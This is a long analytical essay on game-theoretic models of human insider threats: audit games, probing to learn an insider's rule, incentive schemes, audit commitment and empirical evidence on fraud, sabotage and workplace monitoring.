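The defender can fail to learn the insider's rule if the system is too steady. Suppose that *x* stays at 10 and the insider's action stays at 2. He might always choose 2, or he might choose a fifth of *x*. If she raises *x* to 11 and his action rises to 2.2, she knows that he is responding to *x*. Xu and colleagues therefore have the defender add small probing signals to her own actions. They prove that if these signals make the data varied enough, her estimates converge to the true values and her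 strategy to the one she would use if she knew his rule.

In the simulation, a car changes lanes in front of another car. The driver behind, the insider, pretends to make room but wants a light collision so he can claim on the insurance. The front car's target gap is 73 metres and the insider's is zero. If the front driver trusts the insider, the cars collide. With the new method, the front car learns the insider's rule and restores the gap to 73 metres, apart from small oscillations caused by the probing. Restoring the gap takes longer if the front car starts to respond after two or four seconds instead of immediately. Xu and colleagues note that against a more aggressive insider, the safer response may be to abandon the lane change.

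The defender learns the insider's rule, though the paper describes this as identifying his true intention. In the lane-change example, the insider's cost function contains six unknown numbers and his rule only four. Doubling all the weights in the cost function would not change his behaviour, so the defender cannot determine them by observing him.

In the model, the insider chooses his rule as the best response to a defender who suspects nothing, and he keeps to it after she starts to work against him. Knowing the rule is therefore enough for her, and the model does not have to assume that she knows everything about him. This works only because the model assumes he never finds out what she is doing. A real insider who noticed the probing or the correction would probably adapt, and she could not predict how from his old rule.

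The method also requires continuous observation of the system and an insider who acts all the time. These conditions suit a car or a robot better than an office, where an employee might copy one file in March and another in October. A linear rule for the employee's behaviour would also be hard to justify. In an office, the closest equivalent to a probing signal may be bait, which gives him a chance to reveal himself.

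### Scoring the forecasts

Joshi and colleagues, Gutierrez and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all illustrate their methods with invented or simulated insiders, so these examples cannot show whose assumptions about knowledge do the least harm. To find out, researchers would have to record each method's forecasts in advance and score them against what people then did. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

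Some disagreements would take little evidence to settle. In the data-security example, the administrator intuitively put the chance of a large attack on an organisation with anomaly detection at 5%, while the ARA simulation put it at 84%. A single large attack would be about 17 times as likely under the simulation's estimate as under hers. Smaller differences would take much longer to settle. By the usual statistical standards, an organisation would need roughly 200 independent observations to distinguish a theft rate of 5% from one of 10%. In the two-type audit game, that is the difference between never auditing and auditing almost a third of the time.

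Random audits are a better source of data on employee theft than known incidents because they also find thefts that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If an audit reliably reveals a theft, the share of audits that find one is a fair estimate of how often employees steal. At an audit rate of 31.25%, an organisation would collect 200 observations in about 640 opportunities for theft. An administrator who audits only people she already suspects would learn much less about everyone else.

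## Whether the insider's gain is the organisation's loss, and when it arrives

The audit game assumes that the insider gains whatever the organisation loses, and that both sides receive their payoffs at the same time. Joshi and colleagues dispute both assumptions in Liu and colleagues' insider game. Either assumption can be false while the other holds. A thief might gain exactly what his employer loses but wait a year for the money, and an angry technician might take immediate pleasure in damage that earns him nothing.

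### Theft, sabotage and convenience

Theft comes closest to a zero-sum game, because the insider takes something from the organisation, but what he takes is rarely worth the same to both. Peter Williams, for example, must pay far more in restitution than he received for Trenchant's code. By contrast, an employee who sells a design that his employer has abandoned may earn more than the employer loses.

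A saboteur usually harms the organisation without taking anything from it. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* of computer sabotage describes a graphic artist whose company told him that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Angry, he logged in remotely later that day, deleted information and altered the company's website. Moore and colleagues, who drew on the same 49 cases, report losses ranging from $500 to tens of millions of dollars. A zero-sum model would have to assume that the costliest attack was tens of thousands of times more satisfying to the attacker than the cheapest.

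*ZETAR* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) describes employees who break security rules for convenience. For example, someone might move files off an air-gapped network with a USB stick because burning a CD takes longer. He saves a few minutes, and his employer usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a great deal. Huang and Zhu call such people self-interested and believe they are the majority of insiders.

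An audit that finds nothing is also a loss to the organisation but no gain to the insider. A zero-sum model counts that loss as the insider's gain. Removing this gain from the one-shot audit game raises the audit rate only from 31% to 33%, and the theft rate stays at one in sixteen because it depends only on the administrator's payoffs.

The correction matters more in the repeated game. Without the imaginary gains, the job is worth nothing to the insider, so the threat of dismissal has no effect and the audit rate rises from 29% to 33%.

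A real employee has other reasons to keep his job. Suppose the job is worth 1 more per period to him than his best alternative. With a discount factor of 0.8, he would lose future benefits worth 4 if dismissed, and the audit rate falls to 5/(15 + 4), or 26%. If the job is worth 5 more per period, the rate falls to 14%. A good job can therefore replace some of the audits. A zero-sum model cannot represent this, because it would have to count everything the employee likes about his job as a loss to his employer.

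### What planning for the worst can cost

The usual reply to this criticism is that a zero-sum model is a way of planning for the worst, not a description of the insider. This is a good reply if the administrator has no idea what the insider wants, because her limit on the average loss holds whatever his aims are. If she has some idea, following the plan can make her focus on the wrong place.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender can watch only one of two systems each day. The organisation loses 20 if an insider deletes the customer records and 5 if one copies the product designs. Watching a system prevents the loss from an attack on it. The worst-case plan makes both attacks equally harmful on average, so she watches the records 80% of the time and the designs 20%. The organisation then loses 4 on average from either attack.

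But nobody will pay for deleted records, so an insider who wants money will go only for the designs. If saboteurs go only for the records, her best plan depends on how common they are:

| Share of insiders who are saboteurs | Best plan | Average loss | Loss under the worst-case plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always watch the designs | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | Any mixture | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | Always watch the records | 2.5 | 4 |

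The worst-case plan is as good as any other only when exactly a fifth of insiders are saboteurs, but it protects her if she misjudges that share. If she always watches the designs because she thinks 5% are saboteurs, and the true figure is 50%, the organisation loses 10 on average. The worst-case plan is therefore reasonable when she is guessing about motives, but with good evidence about them, the organisation loses more than it needs to by following it.

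A zero-sum model also discourages spending on anything employees would welcome, because whatever benefits the insider must hurt the organisation. A bonus for careful work, for example, counts only as a loss. *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* finds a similar gap in practice, with most organisations relying on constraints, monitoring and punishment while neglecting positive incentives such as supportive management and good relations between coworkers.

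### Paying people to be careful

Liu, Wang and Camp proposed giving careless employees a risk budget in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* (2009), an idea Chen and colleagues later used in their three-player game. Each employee starts a task with a number of risk points that depends on the job. Someone who manages the company's reputation on social networks gets many, while someone in human resources with payroll access gets few. Risky actions use up points. An employee who runs out faces a penalty, such as an audit, compulsory training or loss of access, and one who finishes with points left gets a reward.

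They tested this on 40 undergraduates at Indiana University, most of them in their first year and none studying information security. Each student had to find five screensavers on five different websites. A browser extension showed a warning whenever a student tried to visit a site that a security company had rated high risk, and the student could go ahead or turn back.

Half of the students, chosen at random, saw only the warnings. The other half also had a risk budget, and each risky visit used up 10 to 20 points. These students earned $10 for finishing, plus up to $10 more depending on how many points they had left. They would have earned nothing if they had run out.

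| | Warnings shown | Warnings ignored | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 104 | 81 (78%) | 5 min 45 s |
| Warnings and risk budget | 106 | 11 (10%) | 6 min |

Warnings alone worked about as poorly as they did in the Insider Attack Game. The 210 decisions came from only 40 people, so they are not independent, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

This is evidence against Jiao and colleagues' assumption that incentives cannot influence any careless insider. The students in the first group went ahead despite a warning because somebody else would bear the cost. An employee who opens a convincing phishing email makes no such choice, so a risk budget would probably have less effect on him.

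The incentive was also generous. Students with a budget ignored about 3.5 fewer warnings each. If the budget was 100 points, as an example in the paper implies, this saved each of them more than $5 for about 15 seconds of extra effort. Few employers would pay at that rate. The experiment lasted only a few minutes and did not test smaller rewards.

Liu and colleagues also analysed the scheme as a game. The version below uses invented numbers. The organisation loses 10 if the employee takes risks and 2 if he is careful. The effort of being careful lowers the employee's payoff by 1. If the organisation gives rewards, a careful employee gets 4 and a risk-taker gets 1 for the few points he has left. The organisation's payoff comes first in each cell.

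| | Employee takes risks | Employee is careful |
|---|---|---|
| **No reward** | −10, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Reward** | −11, 1 | −6, 3 |

Both sides do better when the organisation rewards the employee and he takes care (−6, 3) than when neither happens (−10, 0), which is impossible in a zero-sum game. But the second outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. The organisation saves money by withholding the reward whatever the employee does, and an employee who expects no reward takes risks.

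Liu and colleagues point out that repetition can solve this problem, because an organisation that withholds the reward in one round will face risk-takers in the next. If employees never trust it again after a broken promise, withholding the reward saves 4 once and costs 4 in every later round, so the organisation does better to keep paying if its discount factor is at least 0.5. A contract that obliged it to pay would work even in a single round, because the organisation would then have moved first.

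### Telling people when to expect a strict audit

Huang and Zhu's ZETAR, which stands for zero-trust audit and recommendation, influences what employees believe instead of what they earn. It works as follows:

1. The administrator assesses whether the organisation is currently at high or low risk. Employees do not know the result.
2. She picks a strict or a lenient audit at random, following a fixed policy that makes strict audits more likely when the risk is high. Employees know the policy but not her pick.
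3. Before the audit, she recommends to the employee that he comply with the rule or that he need not. Her recommendation depends on the audit she has picked, and he knows how she chooses it.
4. He works out what the recommendation reveals about the audit and does whatever suits him best. She then carries out the audit and applies any penalty.

The recommendation is useful because it reveals part of what the administrator knows. Suppose an employee who breaks a rule saves himself trouble worth 5 if the audit is lenient and loses 10 if it is strict. He complies if he thinks the chance of a strict audit is at least one in three. The administrator can run strict audits on only 20% of days. If she tells him nothing, he breaks the rule every day.

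Now suppose she recommends compliance on every strict day and on half of the lenient ones. She makes this recommendation on 60% of days, and a third of those are strict, which is just enough to make him comply. On the other 40%, he knows that the audit is lenient and breaks the rule. Compliance rises from zero to 60% of days without any extra audits.

The employee still gains an average of 2 a day, because he now gains 5 on 40% of days. If the organisation's payoffs were exactly opposed to his, it would be no better off either. Huang and Zhu prove that no scheme of recommendations can help the defender in any such game. But if catching a rule-breaker is worth nothing to the organisation, the scheme cuts its average loss from 4 to 2.

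Even an employee who ranks every outcome in the opposite order to the organisation can be open to persuasion. If catching him is worth 1 to the organisation, the rankings are still opposed, but recommendations cut the average loss from 3.8 to 2. Persuasion depends on whether the sizes of the payoffs match, which a ranking does not show. Huang and Zhu advise telling employees everything if they want what the organisation wants.

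In the case study, the organisation is at high risk 20% of the time, and the administrator picks a strict audit with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.3 when it is low. If the employee dislikes compliance in itself, the best recommendations raise the defender's average payoff from −0.64 to 0.73. If he likes it, the defender's payoff stays at 1.8, because he would have complied anyway. These figures were calculated from assumed payoffs, not measured in a trial with employees, so they are more useful for illustrating which employees respond to recommendations than for estimating how much they respond.

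There is good reason to doubt that real employees would respond so well. The best recommendations leave the employee indifferent between complying and not, so they work only if he complies when indifferent. The false warnings in the Insider Attack Game relied on the same kind of indifference, and most players ignored them. The administrator could make compliance strictly better for the employee by recommending it on only a quarter of lenient days. Breaking the rule after a recommendation to comply would then leave him 2.5 worse off on average, but he would comply on 40% of days instead of 60%.

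Huang and Zhu also show what she could do without knowing an employee's payoffs. She tries recommendations that reveal different amounts about the audit and checks whether he follows them, halving the range of possibilities each time until she finds the point at which he stops complying. This assumes that he always does what suits him that day. An employee who realised what she was doing could deliberately ignore a few recommendations, so that she would conclude he was hard to persuade and tell him about more of the lenient days.

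### Gains that arrive later

A thief may have to wait for his money, as Williams did. Suppose the buyer in the audit game pays the 5 three periods after the theft. With a discount factor of 0.8 per period, the payment is worth 5 × 0.8³, or 2.56, to the insider when he decides whether to steal.

A stochastic game can represent this delay with three extra states, in which the insider has stolen the file and is waiting for his money. He receives the 5 in the last of them. The state before it is worth 4 to him, the one before that 3.2, and the theft itself 2.56. Shapley's equation needs no changes, because it already adds the discounted value of the next state to the current payoff. The objection about immediate payoffs therefore applies to one-shot games, and to stochastic games only when their states leave out pending gains. Lye and Wing's attacker waits in this way when he installs a sniffer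 and comes back later for the passwords.

Waiting also gives the organisation time to find him. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of doing so in each of the three periods, before the buyer pays. Even if discovery only cost him the payment, the theft would be worth 2.56 × 0.9³, or 1.87. If he also pays the usual penalty of 10, the values are:

- last waiting period: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5
- second waiting period: 0.9 × 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.52
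- first waiting period: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.52 − 0.1 × 10 ≈ 0.09
- the theft itself: 0.8 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08

A theft that was worth 5 to the insider is now worth almost nothing. In the version of the audit game where he gains nothing by waiting, the audit rate needed to deter him falls from 33% to 20% because of the delay alone, and the risk of later discovery lowers it further, to less than 1%. An organisation that is good at tracing old thefts can therefore audit current activity much less often.

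Delay can also undo the zero-sum assumption by itself if the thief and the organisation discount the future differently. Say the thief gains 5 three periods from now and the organisation loses the same 5. If the thief's discount factor is 0.8 and the organisation's is 0.99, the gain is worth only 2.56 to him today, while the loss is worth 4.85 to the organisation.

The extra states enlarge the model. If the insider can have one theft waiting at each of the three stages, each original state becomes eight. A worse problem is that the administrator usually cannot see them. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* of the banking sector describes a logic bomb, hidden code that does its damage after a set time or when a particular event occurs. In March 2002 it deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers at a financial company, which spent about $3 million on repairs. Until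 it went off, the system was in a dangerous state that looked normal, as it would with a hidden back door.

### The timing of real incidents

Insiders often start offending long after they are hired. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined fraud in the American financial sector. The insiders it studied had worked for their employer for more than five years on average before they began, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Managing The Insider Threat* (2013).

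Spies can also start years after they are vetted. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, note that Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation and Jonathan Pollard five years after a repeat investigation. Vetting may have missed something, or the men may have changed. A Bayesian game that fixes each employee's type at the start leaves out the possibility that they changed.

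Fraud then tends to continue for a long time. In the financial-sector cases, an average of 32 months passed between the start of the fraud and its detection. Infosecurity Magazine reports that frauds detected sooner than this cost $382,750 on average, and those that lasted longer about $479,000. A much larger and more recent collection is ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), in which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 2,402 cases that its members had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months. (An average is usually higher than a median here, because a few frauds go on for many years.)

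| Time before detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–24 months | 22% | $150,000–$168,000 |
| 25–60 months | 17% | $250,000–$800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

These durations fit fairly well with a model in which the organisation has the same chance of discovering a fraud every month. A median of 12 months implies a chance of about 5.6% a month. At that rate, the organisation would discover 29% of frauds within six months and miss 3% for more than five years, compared with the 33% and 5% that ACFE found. A stochastic game with a fixed chance of discovery per period is therefore a reasonable description of fraud. But 5.6% is probably too high, because investigators can report only the frauds that somebody discovered.

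Losses in the table rise with the length of the fraud, and ACFE puts the typical loss at $9,400 for each month that a fraud continues. Part of this pattern reflects who commits the longer frauds. The median fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for an ordinary employee. Catching a clerk in month 6 instead of month 24 would therefore probably save less than the table suggests.

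ACFE also found that active methods detected fraud sooner. Surveillance and monitoring detected frauds after a median of 6 months and automated data monitoring after 7, compared with 24 for frauds discovered through the police. However, monitoring may just catch the kinds of fraud that are easiest to see. Tips uncovered 43% of all frauds, far more than any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. An organisation that wants to shorten frauds therefore has reason to invest in reporting channels as well as software. This fits the large part that co-workers play in Joshi and colleagues' second model.

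Sabotage, by contrast, does its harm all at once. Most organisations in the Secret Service and CERT's 49 cases noticed the attack only when a system malfunctioned or stopped working. By then it is too late to prevent the harm, so any warning has to come from the insider's preparation.

That warning is often short. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT found that 62% of the saboteurs they studied had planned the attack, but that the planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases. In *Identifying indicators of insider threats*, Claycomb, Huth and colleagues (2013) drew up timelines of sabotage cases and looked for malicious acts that somebody could have observed before the attack. In nearly 71% of the cases there was no such act, or the first came less than a day before the attack.

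Moore and colleagues' figures are less encouraging than they first appear. In the 30 cases they modelled, 87% of the insiders had done something on a computer beforehand that the organisation failed to detect. But they chose cases with detailed files and counted acts such as failing to document software and using the internet inappropriately. Many honest employees do these things, so if software raised an alarm each time, most of the alarms would be false.

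Behavioural signs give more notice of an attack. In 97% of Moore and colleagues' cases, the saboteur had already worried supervisors or coworkers, for example through conflicts, absences or poor work. Claycomb and colleagues also found that the earlier signs were mostly behavioural. Neither study shows how many employees behave this way and never commit sabotage, so managers should treat such behaviour as a reason to talk to the employee, not as evidence of a plot.

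The threat of punishment may have little effect at this stage, because 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences could be. In the audit game, such an insider acts as if the penalty were close to zero, and no realistic audit rate will deter him. The administrator can still limit what the insider can do.

The best time to do so is often predictable. A particular event, such as a dismissal or a dispute, triggered 92% of the attacks, and the organisation usually knows about a dismissal before the employee does. At that point the administrator should close the known accounts and search for hidden ones. In 26% of the cases, the employer had not even disabled the insider's own access.

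## Existing defences and the order of moves

Joshi and colleagues object that earlier game models ignore an organisation's existing defences and that the insider game has both sides choose at the same time. They note that Kantzavelou and Katsikas let the players take turns, but with the attacker going first. An analyst can add existing defences to a stochastic game fairly easily. The order of moves matters more, because it can change how much the organisation loses even when the defences stay the same.

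### Adding existing defences to a stochastic game

The starting state of a stochastic game can include the controls the organisation already has, and the payoffs and transition probabilities can reflect how well those controls work.

If the organisation in the repeated audit game already has access controls that make half of all unaudited thefts fail harmlessly, an unaudited theft gains the insider 2.5 on average instead of 5. With a discount factor of 0.8, Shapley's equation then gives the administrator an audit rate of 17.6%, down from 29.1%. The value of the game falls from 1.456 to 0.88, so the existing controls save the organisation about 0.58 in total.

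This calculation assumes the controls are already in place. To decide whether to buy them, the defender would have to solve the game with and without them and compare the saving with their price. Her purchase decision would then be the first move, which the insider sees before he acts, making the sequence of moves much like the one Joshi and colleagues recommend.

The model also predicts, oddly, that the controls increase attempted thefts, from 5.8% of periods to 7.0%. Successful unaudited thefts fall from 4.1% to 2.9%, but attempts rise because each one now does less damage, so it takes more of them to make auditing worthwhile. Real controls might discourage a thief from trying at all, or annoy an honest employee enough to steal. An analyst could add a state in which staff are resentful, but would need evidence from outside the game to estimate how likely each control is to cause that resentment.

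### Knowing the audit rate and seeing the audit

In the one-shot audit game, publishing the audit rate leaves the administrator's average loss unchanged at 0.3125. If the insider can instead see each day whether she is auditing, perhaps because she has to ask his manager for the logs, he waits when she audits and steals when she doesn't. Her best option is then to audit every day, which more than triples her average loss, to 1.

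Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) stress the same distinction in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. A defender who commits to a set of probabilities reveals only those, but if she picks a fixed plan at random and then reveals it, the attacker knows exactly what she will do.

If the insider moves first and the administrator sees what he did before deciding whether to audit, she audits only when he has stolen. He therefore waits instead of stealing, and the organisation loses nothing. A model in which the insider moves first can make the administrator's position look much better than it is, unless it also accounts for how little she sees.

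### An audit game without opposed payoffs

A zero-sum game does not show the main benefit of announcing an audit rate. In the non-zero-sum version below, the organisation loses 5 from a theft unless the administrator audits, and it loses 1 with every audit. The insider gains 5 from an unaudited theft, loses 10 if caught, and gets nothing if he waits. The organisation's payoff comes first in each cell.

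| | Administrator audits | Administrator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider steals** | −1, −10 | −5, 5 |
| **Insider waits** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the administrator audits a third of the time, which leaves the insider indifferent between stealing and not stealing. He steals a fifth of the time, so she expects to lose 1 point whether she audits or not, since an unaudited theft loses 5 points and 5 × 1/5 = 1. The organisation loses 1 point on average, a third of it from audits and two thirds from unaudited thefts, which is the same as it would lose if she audited every time.

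If she commits to auditing slightly more than a third of the time and the insider knows this, stealing has a negative expected payoff, so he waits. She audits about as often as before, but the thefts stop and the organisation loses only the cost of the audits, about 0.33. In the simultaneous game he could not always wait, because she would then have had no reason to audit. With the commitment, she keeps auditing even when he waits.

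| What the players know when they choose | Average loss, zero-sum game | Average loss, game above |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.31 | 1 |
| The insider knows the audit rate but not today's decision | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| The insider sees today's decision | 1 | 1 |
| The administrator sees whether he has stolen, then decides | 0 | 0 |

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates the advantage of commitment with a game in which one of the leader's two options always gives her 1 more than the other. In simultaneous play, she picks the better option and gets 1. If she commits to playing the worse option half the time, the other player changes his choice and she averages 2.5. An audit that everybody expects to find nothing is a similar worse option, and it benefits the defender only because the insider knows it may happen.

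Commitment can help in other games too. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that a defender who can commit never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her equilibrium strategy. This assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the action the defender prefers, which she can usually ensure by adjusting her probabilities slightly. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, apart from some degenerate games, a player does strictly better by committing if both players mix over all their actions in equilibrium and her equilibrium strategy is not also the one with the best worst-case payoff. The game above meets this condition, because the defender's best worst-case strategy is to audit every time.

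### Keeping the promise

Once an administrator's announced audit rate has stopped the thefts, her audits will find nothing, and someone will suggest cutting them. Suppose she secretly stops auditing, and the two go back to simultaneous play for good once the insider notices. She saves a third of a point per period until he notices and loses two thirds of a point per period afterwards. If he takes *n* periods to notice and her discount factor is *δ*, she does at least as well by keeping her promise if *δ*ⁿ ≥ 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.95, this holds if he notices within 21 periods.

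Some insiders do notice gaps in the defences. In *Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat (MERIT)*, Cappelli, Desai and colleagues drew on the same 49 sabotage cases as Moore and colleagues. They report that some system administrators created hidden accounts because they knew nobody audited accounts. The company they invented for training has good access controls at first, but lets them slip as other priorities compete for attention.

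A small chance that the attacker will discover the defender's true audit rate may be enough to stop her from auditing less than he expects. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker learns the defender's probabilities only some of the time, and neither side knows in advance whether he will. In the game above, if the insider waits because he expects her to audit a third of the time, she could save a third of a point by not auditing. But if he has a chance *s* of discovering this before he acts, she also loses an average of 5*s*. She therefore gains by not auditing only if *s* is below 1/15, or about 7%. However, the same game has a worse equilibrium, in which an insider who cannot see the audit rate still steals a fifth of the time.

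### When the order changes the plan as well

In the game above, the order of moves changed the organisation's loss but hardly changed the audit rate. Korzhyk and colleagues show that this is common in security games, where a defender protects some of a set of targets, an attacker picks one to attack, and protecting that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Los Angeles airport used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols.

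The defender's best commitment is provably also a Nash equilibrium strategy if her guards can always choose to cover only some of the targets they could cover. She can then use the same plan whether or not the attacker can observe it. Air marshals do not meet this condition, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. Someone reviewing access logs normally would, since she can skip any file.

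The result fails if the attacker can hit several targets at once, as two insiders could. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the attacker hits two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if he attacks the first target, or 10 if she has covered it. She loses 3 if he attacks either of the others, or nothing if she has covered it. If the players move simultaneously, she never covers the first target, because doing so saves only 1. The attacker therefore always hits it, and she loses 12.5 on average. If he can see her plan, she covers the first target two thirds of the time, just often enough to make him attack the other two instead, and her average loss falls to 5. So a defence that does little to limit damage can still be worth having if insiders know about it.

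For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues also generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With a single attack, the best commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, even when guards had to cover targets in fixed groups. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed far more often. The choice of model therefore matters more for an organisation with many potential thieves, and the calculation is also harder. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that finding a leader's best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) covers the case where each of an organisation's auditors may be able to check only some kinds of violation.

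### What to show and what to hide

*Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital and an employee who might misuse its records. It assumes that the employee learns the audit strategy, either through surveillance or because the hospital publishes it, and argues that auditing, like encryption, should work even when everyone knows the method. The hospital also chooses the punishment. A harsher punishment deters misuse with fewer audits, but it can create a bad working atmosphere and lower productivity.

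In the game above, the audit rate needed to deter theft is 5/(5 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty. Suppose each point of penalty also costs the organisation 0.05 per round in lost productivity. A penalty of 20 would require audits 20% of the time and cost 1.2 per round in audits and lost productivity, compared with 0.83 for the original penalty of 10. The total cost is lowest, at 0.75, with a penalty of 5 and audits half the time.

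Publishing the audit rate also means that the organisation doesn't have to rely on what employees happen to see. Suppose an insider judges the rate only from the audits he has seen, and steals if there were three or fewer on the last ten occasions. If the organisation audits 34% of the time, he will wrongly conclude 54% of the time that theft is worthwhile, and the organisation will lose 2.1 on average. Its average loss is lowest, at 0.70, when it audits about 65% of the time. That is still less than in simultaneous play, but about twice the loss when the insider knows and believes the audit rate.

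Economists have argued about how much it matters if the other side observes a commitment imperfectly. Korzhyk and colleagues trace the debate to Kyle Bagwell, who questioned in 1995 whether committing to a fixed action has any value in that case. Later work found that a leader who commits to a mixed strategy keeps her advantage.

Letting attackers see the defences hurts the defender when those defences are badly placed. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (Azim and Abdallah, 2024) models a defender who divides a budget between two sites, sometimes making mistakes, and an attacker who sees the division before choosing a site. If the budget is 10 and the sites are equally valuable, the defender should spend 5 on each. Spending 6 and 4 makes her expected loss 2.7 times as high, because the attacker chooses the weaker site. Organisations that inherited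 their controls from earlier managers may have many such weak spots, and employees have had years to find them.

The details of an investigation are usually worth hiding. The Software Engineering Institute (2018), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, advises anyone investigating an employee in the accounting department to request logs for several people, to avoid alerting the suspect. It also recommends random audits, partly because they provide cover for such requests, so a known audit programme can help to conceal a secret inquiry. The institute warns, however, that employees may work out a programme's strategy from the behaviour it reacts to, and a senior insider such as Peter Williams may already know the strategy.

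Hospitals combine visible and hidden defences. As *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) explains, they give staff broad access to patient records because treatment can't wait for permission. Software raises an alert when someone opens the record of, for example, a neighbour or colleague, and an auditor later examines only some of the alerts. The paper presents a model for deciding when to warn the user at the time of access. A user who sees the warning knows that the access has been flagged, but not whether anyone will follow it up.

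### How employees react to monitoring

The best evidence that defences change insiders' behaviour comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studies 392 American restaurants in five chains that adopted software to detect theft by waiters, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the cash. The software sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The supplier installed it at different times, for reasons apparently unrelated to each restaurant's level of theft, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with those still waiting for it.

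Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, which would fit waiters gradually learning what their managers could see. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7%. That is more than a hundred times the measured fall in theft, so either the software stopped a lot of theft that it could not identify, or waiters worked harder for tips to replace what they had been stealing. Tips did rise slightly as a share of the bill. Waiters could have switched to thefts that the software missed, but because revenue rose, this probably did not cancel the benefit.

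Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice, since they seldom left within two weeks of a report about them. Monitoring can therefore change how many potential thieves an organisation employs, a number that is fixed in the Bayesian audit game.

A field experiment in a call centre tested the effect of the perceived audit rate more directly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a company that paid callers bonuses for charity pledges and deducted any that it could not confirm. The company manipulated the number of bad calls it reported to callers, so that its checks seemed weaker than they were. Cheating rose, but a substantial number of callers did not cheat more. A model with a single type of insider would not represent this difference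 between employees.

Visible detection may also stop people who have already broken a rule from doing so again. In a trial at a medical centre, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* found that an email after a first unauthorised look at a patient's record was 95% effective in preventing another. The researchers did not assign the warnings at random, and the result concerns employees who knew the hospital had caught them, so it is weak evidence about first offences.

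*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), summarised in The Hill's *Employers who spy on their remote workers*, found in two studies that monitoring can backfire. In a survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were substantially more likely to break rules, and even to steal office equipment. This could be because employers monitor the staff they trust least, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 200 employees. They told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance while they did a series of tasks, and that half cheated more when they had the chance.

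The two sets of results may be compatible. The restaurant software identified specific thefts by specific people, and waiters could make up the money honestly. General surveillance gives employees less reason to think that the employer will catch any one act, but it may still make them feel less responsible for what they do. *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, by Bonner, Thiel and colleagues, accepts that monitoring deterred theft in restaurants. A short experiment cannot show whether the reaction lasts, or whether people who cheat on a task would steal from an employer.

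Studies of job performance are just as mixed. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) reports that monitoring was associated with better performance among 223 employees in China, surveyed twice. *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* (Kalischko and Riedl, 2021) weighs possible productivity gains against more stress and lower job satisfaction. Neither result shows how monitoring affects theft or sabotage.

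### Does the evidence support a culture variable?

Joshi and colleagues' second model lets an organisation's culture depend on its defences because, they write, it is "well known" that defences can harm culture. The work they cite gives weaker support than "well known" suggests. In *A behavioral theory of insider-threat risks*, Martinez-Moyano, Rich and colleagues (2008) built a computer simulation from data on security violations and a case study. The simulation shows what their theory implies rather than what happened in a workplace, and they use it to argue against the common belief that more security means less production. Joshi and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues' student experiment, which tested rewards for avoiding risky websites.

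Their remaining source is *Effective Insider Threat Programs*, a 2015 paper by Moore and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, on how such programmes can go wrong. It warns that staff may come to see the programme as an adversary, hide what they do and stop reporting colleagues, and that someone might use it to accuse an innocent person. But the institute describes the investigation as preliminary and recommends precautions "until empirical evidence is available". *Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threat* (2016) recommends making employees feel supported, but it rests on three incidents and a survey of organisations, and calls itself a first step.

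The newer studies better support some kind of culture variable. In an interview with BRINK News, Thiel says that monitoring backfires less where employees feel fairly treated. If so, the same software could have different effects in two companies, so an analyst would be wrong to use one forecast for both. An organisation could measure this with a staff survey, as the call-centre researchers did with statements such as "The company cares about me".

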